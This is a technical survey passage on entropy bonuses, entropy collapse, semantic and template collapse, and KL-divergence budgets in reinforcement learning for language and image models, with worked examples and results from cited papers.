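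Their experiment placed a program in the bottom right corner of a grid of four rooms and gave it 100 steps to reach a reward in the top left corner. The program could move up, down, left or right, and the researchers added copies of the "right" action. With 35 copies, a uniform choice among actions moves right 92% of the time. As they added more copies, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus, stopped reaching the reward and stayed near its starting corner. A corrected version kept reaching the reward. In the entropy formula, it replaces the probability of an action with the total probability of all actions that have the same result. This is the same step as replacing the probability of a phrasing with that of its meaning class.

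On simulated robots, the correction helped considerably when rewards were sparse but made little difference when they were frequent, so the bias seems to do the most harm where the reward gives little guidance. A single check at the end of a long answer is also a sparse reward, but these experiments did not involve language.

In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), Bengio, Jain and colleagues derived the general formula while studying programs that build a molecule piece by piece, often with several possible orders of assembly. They proved that if a policy treats each order as a separate outcome, it produces a molecule with probability proportional to the molecule's reward times its number of orders. Larger molecules have more orders, so such a policy will typically sample them exponentially more often, according to *GFlowNet Foundations*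 (2021).

Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* that text generated from left to right has only one route to each string, so the bias toward outcomes with many routes does not arise between strings. The bias does arise when several strings count as one meaning. For molecules, they lower the reward for each route by an amount that exactly cancels the bias. Doing the same for text would require estimating how many phrasings each meaning has.

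*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that entropy can even favour an outcome with a lower reward. Its example is a choice between two states. In the good state, a tenth of the range of actions earns 1 and the rest earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The action range has length 2, the entropy weight α is 1, and the entropy of a uniform choice over a range is the logarithm of its length. The best total of reward and entropy is therefore about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61 in the good state and −1 + ln 2 = −0.31 in the bad one. The optimal policy favours the bad state because actions there can be spread over the whole range without lowering the reward. In the paper's test, soft actor-critic settled on the bad state, while an algorithm that did not maximise entropy chose the good one. More exploration would not have helped, because the entropy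 term had changed which policy was best.

### Correct and incorrect answers

A fall in entropy can also be harmless, because a policy that stops making mistakes loses the variety of its mistakes. Yu and colleagues separate this effect by applying the same identity to the result of an automatic check. If p is the probability of a correct answer,

H(Y) = H(correct or not) + p H(Y|correct) + (1 − p) H(Y|incorrect).

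The first term is at most 0.69 nats. Suppose correct answers have an entropy of 90 nats and incorrect ones 110, and training raises p from 0.4 to 0.8 without changing either figure. Sequence entropy drops from 102.7 to 94.5 nats, although the correct answers are as varied as before. Sequence entropy can also hold steady while correct answers become less varied. With p at 0.8, losing nine of ten equally common solution methods removes 0.8 × 2.3 ≈ 1.8 nats. If incorrect answers also ramble a little more, raising their entropy from 110 to 119 nats, sequence entropy stays about the same.

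Applying the identity again within the correct answers separates the entropy in the choice of method from the entropy in how the policy writes it out. Among correct answers, only a loss of entropy in the choice of method counts as semantic mode collapse. The entropy that training programs usually log combines all of these parts. Failed solutions contributed more of it per token than successful ones in all 12 trained models for which Yu and colleagues show the comparison.

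Entropy can be split similarly at each token. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) divides the vocabulary into scaffolding, which is connectives such as "wait" and formatting marks, and content, which is everything else. The entropy of the next token is then the uncertainty about which group comes next, plus the uncertainty within each group weighted by that group's probability. In one constructed example, a position where the policy is uncertain about a connective has more total entropy than a position in mid-calculation, but its uncertainty about content is only 0.08 nats, compared with 1.34 nats mid-calculation. In models trained heavily on mathematics or distilled from reasoning models, scaffolding accounted for 26% to 41% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. This split is cruder than one based on meaning, because it counts every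 token outside a chosen list as content.

### When entropy does protect meaning

If each option has exactly one phrasing, within-meaning entropy is zero, so an entropy bonus is a bonus for semantic entropy. This is true of Kuhn and colleagues' answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London", and of a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter. Baram and colleagues prove the corresponding result for actions that all have different outcomes. The guarantee is still useful when each option has a few phrasings. If each has at most three, within-meaning entropy is at most m = 1.10 nats, so a sequence entropy of 2 nats ensures a semantic entropy of at least 0.90 nats, or about 2.5 effective meanings. The guarantee disappears if the policy writes a long chain of reasoning before the letter, because the reasoning adds its own entropy to the total.

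For longer outputs, the best evidence that entropy indicates diversity is statistical. Cheng and colleagues found that entropy per token predicted semantic diversity, measured as the average embedding distance between outputs, after controlling for task, prompt, model family and length. When entropy per token was one standard deviation higher, the log-odds of the diversity score were higher by 0.69 for base models and 2.01 for fine-tuned ones. Entropy is therefore a better indicator of diversity after fine-tuning than before. But the study compared existing models and did not raise entropy with a bonus. A prompt that invites many answers will tend to produce both more entropy and more diversity, and this association could weaken once training rewards entropy directly.

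Entropy is better supported as an aid to exploration. Shen proves that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every token in every context, the gradient of the expected reward is at most twice the sequence entropy. Learning from rewards therefore stalls as sequence entropy approaches zero. Shen's method calculates the entropy bonus over only the most probable tokens and adjusts its coefficient during training, and it consistently outperformed the baselines on mathematics benchmarks. Ignoring improbable tokens removes most of the incentive to produce nonsense. But synonyms are often among the probable tokens, so the bonus still favours meanings with more phrasings.

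Varying apparently empty words can also help exploration, since a policy that writes "wait" may go on to a different calculation than one that writes "thus". Papamichalis and Ruane prove that scaffolding can add to the diversity of answers only through its influence on later content. In a distilled reasoning model, they measured 0.81 nats of shared information between a connective and the first content token after it, which confirms that this influence exists. A different content token may still lead to the same solution, however. Even if the variation leads to a new method, the entropy bonus doesn't specifically preserve that method later in training, because it rewards a nat of entropy in wording just as much as a nat of entropy in method.

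## Experiments in which entropy and diversity came apart

Reinforcement learning can make an image model's output repetitive without changing its entropy. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* that entropy is constant in a common type of image generator, and measured how much variety the images lost during training. Results for language models are less clear-cut because training does change their entropy, but entropy has still been a poor guide to accuracy and to the variety of correct solutions.

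### Image models with fixed entropy

A flow-matching model starts from random noise and turns it into an image over a series of steps. In the form that suits reinforcement learning, the network predicts a mean for the next, slightly cleaner image at each step, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise around that mean. A schedule chosen before training sets the variance v of the noise. If d numbers represent the image, the entropy of one step is

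H = (d/2) ln(2πe v).

Training changes only the predicted mean, which does not appear in this formula. Training can therefore steer every sample toward much the same picture without changing the entropy of each step or of the whole path from noise to image. An exact entropy bonus would be constant and have no effect on training. Just as the entropy of text splits into meaning and wording, the entropy of the path splits into the entropy of the final image and the uncertainty that remains, once the image is known, about how the sampler got there. If the final images lose entropy, the second part grows by the same amount.

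Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.dev, a text-to-image model, with a version of GRPO for flow models. The reward came from PickScore, which predicts which of two images people will prefer. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts and calculated Vendi scores using features from two image encoders, DINO and CLIP. The quality and diversity columns below average several measures, each rescaled so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1.

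| Training | Quality | Diversity | Vendi score (DINO) | Vendi score (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.389 | 5.14 | 2.61 |
| GRPO | 0.685 | 0.010 | 2.82 | 1.69 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.319 | 0.165 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| GRPO with ordinary entropy bonus | 0.473 | 0.018 | 2.74 | 1.74 |
| GRPO with perceptual entropy, weight 0.05 | 0.842 | 0.335 | 4.10 | 2.71 |
| GRPO with perceptual entropy, weight 0.10 | 0.568 | 0.941 | 6.41 | 6.73 |

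The ordinary entropy bonus barely changed diversity and lowered quality. The KL penalty recovered some diversity but eliminated about half of the gain in quality.

The paper's remedy is perceptual entropy. At each step, the method decodes the noisy sample and the predicted mean into pictures, passes both through an image encoder and measures how far apart their features are. Noise raises perceptual entropy only when it changes the picture in ways the encoder detects. Tan and colleagues first tried such terms as separate parts of the objective, but the terms competed with the reward and made training unstable. Adding perceptual entropy to each image's reward before GRPO compares the images worked better and lengthened training steps by only 1% to 3%.

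With a weight of 0.05, the method beat plain GRPO on both quality and diversity. A weight of 0.10 made the images more varied than those of the untrained model, with some loss of quality. Tan and colleagues average the two columns into an overall score, which is 0.755 for this setting and 0.245 for the ordinary bonus. These rescaled scores depend on which methods are in the comparison. A more serious concern is that PickScore supplied both the reward and the features for the bonus in these runs. But a version that used DINO features for the bonus still reached a Vendi score of 5.18 when measured with CLIP, so the gain is not limited to the encoder that training optimised.

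### An exchange rate between entropy and accuracy

Language models set the probability of every token, so training can change their entropy, and it usually lowers it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families on mathematics and coding, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the loss in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. They found that accuracy R and token entropy H closely followed the curve

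R = −a exp(H) + b.

exp(H) is roughly the effective number of next tokens, so accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. The coefficient a is the accuracy gained for each unit drop in exp(H), and b − a is the accuracy the policy would reach at zero entropy. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, a fall in entropy from 0.6 to 0.1 nats would raise accuracy from 34% to 48%, and a further fall to zero would add only two more points. For the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

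Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy with a covariance. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of choosing token a after the text s, and η the size of the update. Under one standard form of policy update, and to a first approximation, the change in entropy at that position is

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( ln π(a|s), A(s, a) ),

with tokens drawn from the policy. Suppose token A has probability 0.8 and an advantage of 0.5, while token B has probability 0.2 and an advantage of −2. The covariance is 0.55, so an update with η = 0.1 should lower entropy by about 0.055 nats. An exact calculation gives a fall from 0.500 to 0.445. If the advantages had the opposite signs, entropy would rise by about the same amount. A pretrained model tends to be right more often when it is confident, which makes the covariance mostly positive and drives entropy down.

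Two remedies follow from this account. Clip-Cov ignores the updates of a few randomly chosen tokens with high covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance. The *Recipe* page for these methods in the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, gives average scores for a 32-billion-parameter model of 45.8 with GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. However, the covariance does not distinguish a choice between two synonyms from a choice between two methods of proof, so it predicts how much entropy a policy loses but not what kind of variety is lost with it.

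### Exceptions to the exchange

Cui and colleagues cautioned that their curve may not be universal, since others had seen different patterns with other models and data. Jin and colleagues then showed that accuracy can rise without a lasting fall in entropy. They applied an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training, and kept strengthening the bonus until entropy recovered. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and passed that of a run without the bonus.

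Accuracy did not consistently rise with entropy across the training variants. Ordinary GRPO had an entropy of 0.018 nats per token and averaged 45.0% on five mathematics benchmarks. The run with the adaptive bonus had 17 times as much entropy and averaged 45.4%. Learning only from tokens with negative or zero advantages gave an entropy of 0.88 and an accuracy of 42.7%. Learning only from tokens with positive or zero advantages gave nearly the same accuracy, 42.3%, with an entropy of 0.015, about 60 times lower. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy also depended on the task, ranging from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

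Selecting tokens by covariance may matter less than Cui and colleagues suggest. When Jin and colleagues ignored the updates of a small random set of tokens with positive advantages, average accuracy was 44.9%, compared with 45.0% for Clip-Cov, which selects tokens by covariance. The random version kept much less entropy (0.06 nats per token, compared with 0.21), which is further evidence that entropy can differ widely while accuracy stays nearly the same.

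Some of the fall in entropy comes from the training procedure. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of samples. To keep these updates small, it stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach that limit, whereas one with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The limit therefore restricts increases for rare tokens in well-rewarded samples, which would have raised entropy. A similar limit on decreases protects rare tokens in poorly rewarded samples. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adjusting the two limits is enough to prevent entropy collapse. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, raising the upper limit to 28% left entropy at 0.54 nats per token instead of 0.018, with average accuracy one point lower.

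In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that common training software rounds log-probabilities in a way that makes increases look larger than they are, so rare tokens hit the upper limit on increases too soon. After they removed the rounding and switched to a more precise number format, entropy rose under a training method that had previously made it collapse on the same task. Some reported cases of entropy collapse may therefore be due more to software settings than to anything inherent in learning from rewards.

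The kind of entropy lost also changes over time. According to *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025), early accuracy gains come with falling entropy on failed answers, while later gains depend on reinforcing uncertain tokens in otherwise predictable passages. A curve of accuracy against total entropy combines the two stages.

### Six training methods compared

Yu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of entropy, accuracy and variety of solutions. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems using six methods: GRPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, DAPO, EP-GRPO and GTPO. DAPO raises the upper limit on probability increases, while EP-GRPO and GTPO are variants that use entropy to adjust updates. Each cell in the table gives the smaller model's result first. Accuracy is measured on the 500 problems in MATH500, and the last column gives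 the share of its effective number of strategies that each model retained.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Strategies retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.6 / 36.0 | 92.8 / 94.8 | 100 / 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 / 71.8 | 93.0 / 93.0 | 94.2 / 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 / 77.2 | 91.2 / 92.6 | 91.1 / 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 / 72.8 | 93.2 / – | 96.0 / 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 / 68.6 | 93.6 / 94.0 | 94.8 / 92.3 |
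| EP-GRPO | 61.4 / 73.2 | 93.2 / 94.8 | 99.9 / 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 / 71.0 | 85.6 / 89.6 | 83.7 / 85.9 |

GTPO drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its accuracies of 61.0% and 71.0% were within three points of GRPO's. Clip-Cov had the highest accuracy at the smaller size and one of the lowest final entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but was less accurate on MATH500 at both sizes, although at the larger size it had the best average across the paper's five benchmarks.

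These rankings are fragile because Yu and colleagues trained each model once, and two of the five benchmarks come from competitions with 30 problems each, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Some of the disorder in the rankings is probably noise. The GTPO result is harder to attribute to noise, because GTPO's entropy was so low and MATH500 has many more problems.

Every method lost some variety of strategy, and GTPO lost the most. How much the percentages mean depends on the starting number of strategies. A policy that went from 1.2 effective strategies to one would retain 83% but have no variety left. Several strategies can also survive at very low token entropy, since 0.005 nats per token over 600 tokens adds up to 3 nats, more than a choice among ten equally likely strategies requires. Methods that retained more strategies generally had higher pass@64, but this pattern comes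 from only six models at one size and five at the other.

Yu and colleagues compared successful and failed answers to the same questions. Failed answers had higher token entropy in all 12 trained models, so the difference does not arise simply because hard problems produce both failure and uncertainty. It was statistically clear in ten of the models. The other two, the GTPO models, had little entropy left in either kind of answer.

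The covariance account, a local theory of entropy loss, correctly predicted whether token entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of the models, and its estimate of the size of the change was usually close. The theory can therefore predict changes in entropy well even though entropy is a poor guide to the models' accuracy.

Controlling the covariance did not guarantee stable training either. The larger Clip-Cov model broke down later in training than the version in the table. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, and accuracy dropped to 0.2%.

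### Tests of a plain entropy bonus

In *DyJR* (2026), a plain token-entropy bonus did not improve accuracy. The paper trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 mathematics problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, GRPO without a KL penalty scored 29.8% with no bonus, 29.7% with the plain bonus, and 30.3% with a bonus whose strength changed during training. Each bonus had only one run, so the safe conclusion is that any benefit was small.

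The paper's own method, also called DyJR, scored 34.1%. It keeps correct answers from the last eight training steps and penalises the policy for moving away from the probabilities it gave those answers when it produced them. The penalty uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average and never exceeds ln 2 nats. The score fell to 29.4% with reverse KL towards the same answers and to 32.5% with forward KL. In this comparison, the choice of divergence affected the score more than the presence of a penalty did.

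DyJR also kept more strategies than GRPO. A language model sorted 16 solutions to each of 50 problems by mathematical approach, ignoring differences in wording and order of calculation. The base model used at least two approaches on 78% of the problems, the GRPO model on 12% and the DyJR model on 58%. The count includes coherent approaches that led to wrong answers, so some of the approaches GRPO lost may have been mistaken ones. The comparison did not include a model with an entropy bonus, so the 29.7% figure is evidence about accuracy only.

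The fall from 78% to 12% is hard to compare with the retention of about 90% that Yu and colleagues found for GRPO, because the experiments differ. Yu and colleagues counted only valid correct solutions, and they trained on about 64,000 sampled answers, whereas the GRPO run in the DyJR comparison used nearly a million. A longer run gives the model more opportunity to concentrate on one approach.

A plain entropy bonus has been hard to control in other experiments. When Tan and colleagues added one to DDPO, another reinforcement learning method for image models, the images still became less varied at a weight of 0.05, and training soon became unstable at 0.10. Cui and colleagues also report that simple entropy regularisation was ineffective for reasoning models. *EntroPIC* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before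 training. A fixed weight that is too small at the start, when entropy falls quickly, can be too large later.

### Training with controlled entropy

Petrenko and colleagues make the strongest case for preserving entropy. Their method REPO lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones. After each round of sampling, it doubles the strength of this adjustment if entropy is below its starting level and halves it if above. The adjustment can also change sign to bring entropy back down. A second method, ADAPO, controls entropy by raising or lowering the upper limit on probability increases.

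Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks through simulated apps. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy. REPO and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they modified, and the gains were larger on AppWorld than on mathematics. The researchers suggest that the models had already been trained heavily on mathematics, so those problems required less exploration.

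Checkpoints with more cumulative entropy, summed over training so far, also had higher test accuracy. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears that entropy improves accuracy, because cumulative entropy can only increase during training and accuracy usually increases too. Later checkpoints would therefore tend to have higher values of both even if entropy had no effect on accuracy.

Petrenko and colleagues got better evidence from a second round of training. They trained models on mathematics and then on AppWorld, or in the opposite order, with three random seeds each. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those first trained with REPO continued to explore and improve. Since REPO differs from GRPO only in its entropy control, this result supports the view that entropy affects later learning.

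A variant of REPO is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary entropy bonus with a more efficient estimator. Given that plain bonuses failed, its success suggests that the coefficient has to respond to training. However, explicit entropy control was not essential. A simpler method that makes one update per batch of fresh samples and has no entropy term achieved the paper's highest AppWorld scores, 79% on the normal test and 71% on the harder one. These results concern accuracy and the ability to keep learning, so they don't establish that the policies retained more kinds of solution.

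### Template collapse

A policy can also give varied answers that have little to do with the prompt, like a holiday assistant that draws from the same ten places for every request. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse when it happens to a model's reasoning. Let X be the prompt and T the reasoning text. Then

H(T) = I(X; T) + H(T|X).

The last term, H(T|X), is the average entropy for a given prompt, which training logs track. The mutual information I(X; T) measures how much the text depends on the prompt. Suppose users make four kinds of request equally often. If the assistant chooses uniformly among the same ten places each time, H(T|X) is 2.30 nats and the mutual information is zero. If each kind of request has its own ten places, H(T|X) is still 2.30 nats, but the mutual information is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. An entropy bonus calculated for each prompt would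 be the same for both assistants.

To estimate this dependence, Wang and colleagues take a batch of prompts with their reasoning texts and calculate how likely each text would be after each prompt in the batch. They then count how often a text is most likely after the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, this would happen 1.56% of the time for a policy that ignores its input.

Wang and colleagues trained small models as agents on tasks that included puzzles, mathematics and web shopping. Without any correction, the outputs became less dependent on the prompt before success rates fell, while entropy for each prompt stayed high. They then varied the strength of the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and a filter on the training prompts. Across these runs, the best measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Neither predicts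 success strongly, and higher entropy went with slightly lower success. Changing the bonus or the KL penalty mostly changed entropy and rarely restored dependence on the prompt, and pushing entropy too high made performance collapse.

Their explanation starts with prompts on which every attempt earns the same reward. The advantages are then all zero, so only the entropy and KL terms contribute to the update. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by the variance of their rewards, the part of the update due to reward grew with the variance, while the part due to the entropy and KL terms stayed about the same size. Many updates on low-variance prompts could therefore gradually reduce the differences between the model's responses to different prompts, because the reward contributes too little to preserve them.

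The filter removes those prompts. With PPO, an older relative of GRPO, filtering raised the best success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. It helped in most other settings too, but lowered GRPO's result on a navigation task by three points. The benefit disappeared when Wang and colleagues made the outcomes of moves almost entirely random, because differences in reward then reflected luck.

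The explanation is more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty. The bonus favours randomness whatever the prompt asks for. The KL penalty compares the policy with a reference whose answers already depend on the prompt, so it should help preserve that dependence. Even if the penalty is equally strong on every prompt, it can pull the policy towards different text for different prompts. In the experiments, a stronger KL penalty mainly kept the policy near its reference and did not make its reasoning more responsive to the prompt.

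## What a KL budget allows and forbids

A KL budget is the total KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats per output, that a trained policy is allowed to reach or has reached. A small budget limits how far the distribution over meanings can move, whereas high sequence entropy can coexist with a single meaning. If the reference policy recommends ten places equally often, a budget of 2.3 nats per answer or more no longer rules out collapse to a single place, and published experiments have reached KL divergences well above that.

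### From text to meaning

Take one prompt and any rule for sorting outputs into meaning classes. Write π(c) for the policy's probability of class c and π(y|c) for the probability of output y once its class is known, with π₀ for the same quantities under the reference. Each output belongs to exactly one class, so π(y) = π(c) π(y|c), and the log-ratio inside the KL splits in two:

ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) = ln( π(c) / π₀(c) ) + ln( π(y|c) / π₀(y|c) ).

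Averaging over outputs drawn from π turns the left side into the sequence KL. On the right, it gives the KL between the two distributions over meanings, plus the average KL between wordings of the same meaning:

KL(sequences) = KL(meanings) + E[ KL(wordings within a meaning) ].

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves

KL(meanings) ≤ KL(sequences).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) states it for a whole family of divergences. Here the transformation replaces each output with its meaning class. The result holds for any rule that assigns outputs to classes, fine or coarse, and does not require a limit on the number of wordings. The two sides are equal when training leaves the relative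 probabilities of the wordings within each class unchanged.

The inequality gives only an upper bound. If the sequence KL is 0.1 nats, the KL between the distributions over meanings is at most 0.1 nats. But a sequence KL of 50 nats could come entirely from a change in tone or layout, with the ten places still equally likely, so a large KL is not evidence of semantic mode collapse.

For very small budgets, Pinsker's inequality gives a simple limit. With a budget of B nats, the probability of any event can change by at most √(B/2). A budget of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 10 percentage points, but at 2 nats the bound reaches 100 points and no longer restricts the change. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies this inequality to bounded rewards.

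### The price of certainty

Suppose training makes the policy always produce outputs from some set A, such as answers that recommend Lisbon, and the reference produces them with probability p. For any output in A, π₀(y) = p π₀(y|A). Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = ln(1/p) + KL(π ‖ π₀(·|A)).

The last term is zero only if π equals the reference conditioned on A, which drops every output outside A and divides the remaining probabilities by p. Certainty therefore costs at least ln(1/p) nats, and conditioning costs exactly that. Raising the probability of A from p to some q below 1 costs at least

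kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ),

which is the KL between two yes-or-no draws.

| Reference probability p | Nats to reach 50% | Nats to reach 90% | Nats to reach certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.0001 | 3.91 | 7.96 | 9.21 |

In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) take the conditioned reference as the ideal target for text that must always satisfy a constraint. They point out that fine-tuning alone can't quite guarantee this, because the fine-tuned model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

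Blocking unwanted tokens during sampling guarantees that they never appear, but it can use more of the KL budget than conditioning the reference on their absence. Suppose a reference starts its answer with A or B equally often, then writes a forbidden word 90% of the time after A and never after B. Blocking the word leaves A and B equally likely and gives a KL of 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15 nats. Conditioning on the word's absence gives a KL of only ln(1/0.55) ≈ 0.60 nats, because it also shifts probability towards B. After conditioning, A starts only about 9% of answers, so the method with the lower KL keeps less variety in the opening.

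Kim and colleagues also proved that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient model that writes token by token can reproduce the conditioned distribution in every case. The constraint might, for instance, require a valid solution to a hard puzzle, and one could then tell from the exact probabilities whether the puzzle has a solution. Sampling from the reference until an output satisfies the constraint gives the right distribution, but if each sample succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average. The minimum KL divergence from the reference needed to always satisfy the constraint is the logarithm of that number.

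### Ten destinations

If the holiday assistant always recommends the same one of the ten places but varies its wording as much as before, its KL divergence from the reference is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, or 0.023 nats per token over a 100-token answer. If it repeats a single typical answer word for word, the divergence is about 100 nats, because at 1 nat per token the reference produces such an answer with probability of about e^−100. The divergence is therefore more than 40 times as large when the assistant loses all variety as when it loses only the variety of places.

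When the reference chooses equally among m meanings, the KL between meanings is ln m minus the policy's semantic entropy. A budget of B nats then guarantees

H(Z) ≥ ln m − B,

or at least m e^−B effective meanings. For the ten places, a budget of 1 nat guarantees 3.7. At 2.30 nats the guarantee falls to one effective meaning, which every policy satisfies, so the bound is empty. For an unequal reference, complete collapse becomes possible once B reaches ln(1/p_max), where p_max is the probability of the likeliest meaning. If the reference already recommends Lisbon 70% of the time, that takes only 0.36 nats. The protection is weakest where the reference had little variety to begin with.

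Removing a single meaning requires even less KL divergence, so a budget too small to make a rare answer common can easily be large enough to eliminate it. Removing a meaning of probability p while keeping the others in proportion produces a divergence of ln(1/(1 − p)), which is close to p when p is small. Dropping one of the ten places uses 0.105 nats, and dropping a place that the reference recommends 1% of the time uses 0.01.

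A KL penalty subtracts reward for each nat of divergence instead of imposing a fixed budget. At the coefficient of 0.001 used for DeepSeek-R1, the objective given earlier would subtract 0.0023 units of reward for the collapse onto one place.

### A ceiling on rare events

A budget too small to make an event certain still limits how common the event can become. Expanding the formula for two outcomes gives

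kl(q, p) = q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(q),

where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no draw with probability q. The middle term is never negative and h(q) is at most ln 2. Since kl(q, p) can't exceed the budget B, it follows that

q ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

Gerchinovitz and colleagues use this step to extend Fano's inequality, a classical result about error rates in choosing between hypotheses. If B is 2 nats and the reference produces some kind of answer once in a million times, the policy can produce it at most 2.69/13.82, or 19.5%, of the time. Solving for q exactly lowers the limit to 17.9%. A policy reaches that limit by multiplying the probability of every such answer by the same factor, here about 179,000. The calculation doesn't show that training will do this, only that a budget of 0.02 nats per token over 100 tokens, or 2 nats in total, allows it.

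The simple formula is less accurate for small budgets. When B is 0.1, it gives 5.7%, but the exact limit is 1.2%. When B is above ln(1/p) − ln 2, the formula gives more than 100% and so provides no information, even though a probability of 100% requires B to be at least ln(1/p).

The ceiling depends on the logarithm of p, so it falls slowly as events become rarer. Reducing p from one in a million to one in a trillion only halves the simple ceiling, to 9.7%. A budget of 2 nats guarantees that an event stays below 1% of answers only if its reference probability is below about 10^−89.

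### Averages over tokens and prompts

Per-token averages make these amounts look negligible. If the name of the place is a single token and nothing else changes, the collapse onto one place adds 2.30 nats of KL at that token and zero at the other 99, but the training log shows only the average, 0.023.

Reasoning models change unevenly too. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with two versions trained by RLVR. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much each next-token distribution had changed along answers that the trained versions wrote to competition problems. There was almost no change at more than 83% of token positions for the version trained with DAPO, which had no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for the version trained with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. The average change was greatest near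 the start of an answer, where a model tends to commit to an approach.

Meng and colleagues then let the original model write answers but had the SimpleRL model choose tokens where the two differed most. Substituting about 38 tokens per answer, fewer than 4% of the total, raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 8% to over 25%, the SimpleRL model's own level. Substituting 29 tokens from the original model into the SimpleRL model's answers was enough to lower accuracy to about 8% again. The DAPO model had improved more, and removing its gain took 173 tokens. These experiments measured accuracy and did not measure how many solution methods survived. They do show that a few token choices can determine the outcome of a long answer, and a per-token average gives those choices no special weight.

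Averaging over prompts can hide even larger changes. Mroueh's statement of the problem, like most training objectives, constrains the average KL over prompts. If one prompt in ten asks for a holiday destination, the assistant can collapse completely on those prompts and leave the rest unchanged, for an average of 0.23 nats. An average of 0.1 nats allows 10 nats on each of 1% of prompts. On those prompts, the policy could always do something the reference does once in 22,000 answers.

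Gerchinovitz and colleagues proved that a weaker form of the ceiling on rare events still holds after this averaging, with the average KL, the average reference probability and the average new probability in place of B, p and q. With an average KL of 0.1 nats, an event that the reference produces once in a million answers can therefore make up at most 1.2% of all answers. The event could still be certain on some prompts. Making it certain on one prompt requires a KL of 13.8 nats there, so an average of 0.1 nats allows this on about 0.7% of prompts.

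An average KL also covers only the prompts included in it, so a low value on the training prompts doesn't limit what the policy does on kinds of prompts left out of training.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. This defines a new policy without any training, and researchers often use its KL from the reference as a benchmark for trained policies.

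Suppose no two outputs have the same score and each output is individually very unlikely. Let u be the share of the reference's outputs that score no higher than a given output. For one random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 outputs must all score lower. The log-ratio of the two densities is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n. The KL is therefore

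ln n − (n − 1)/n.

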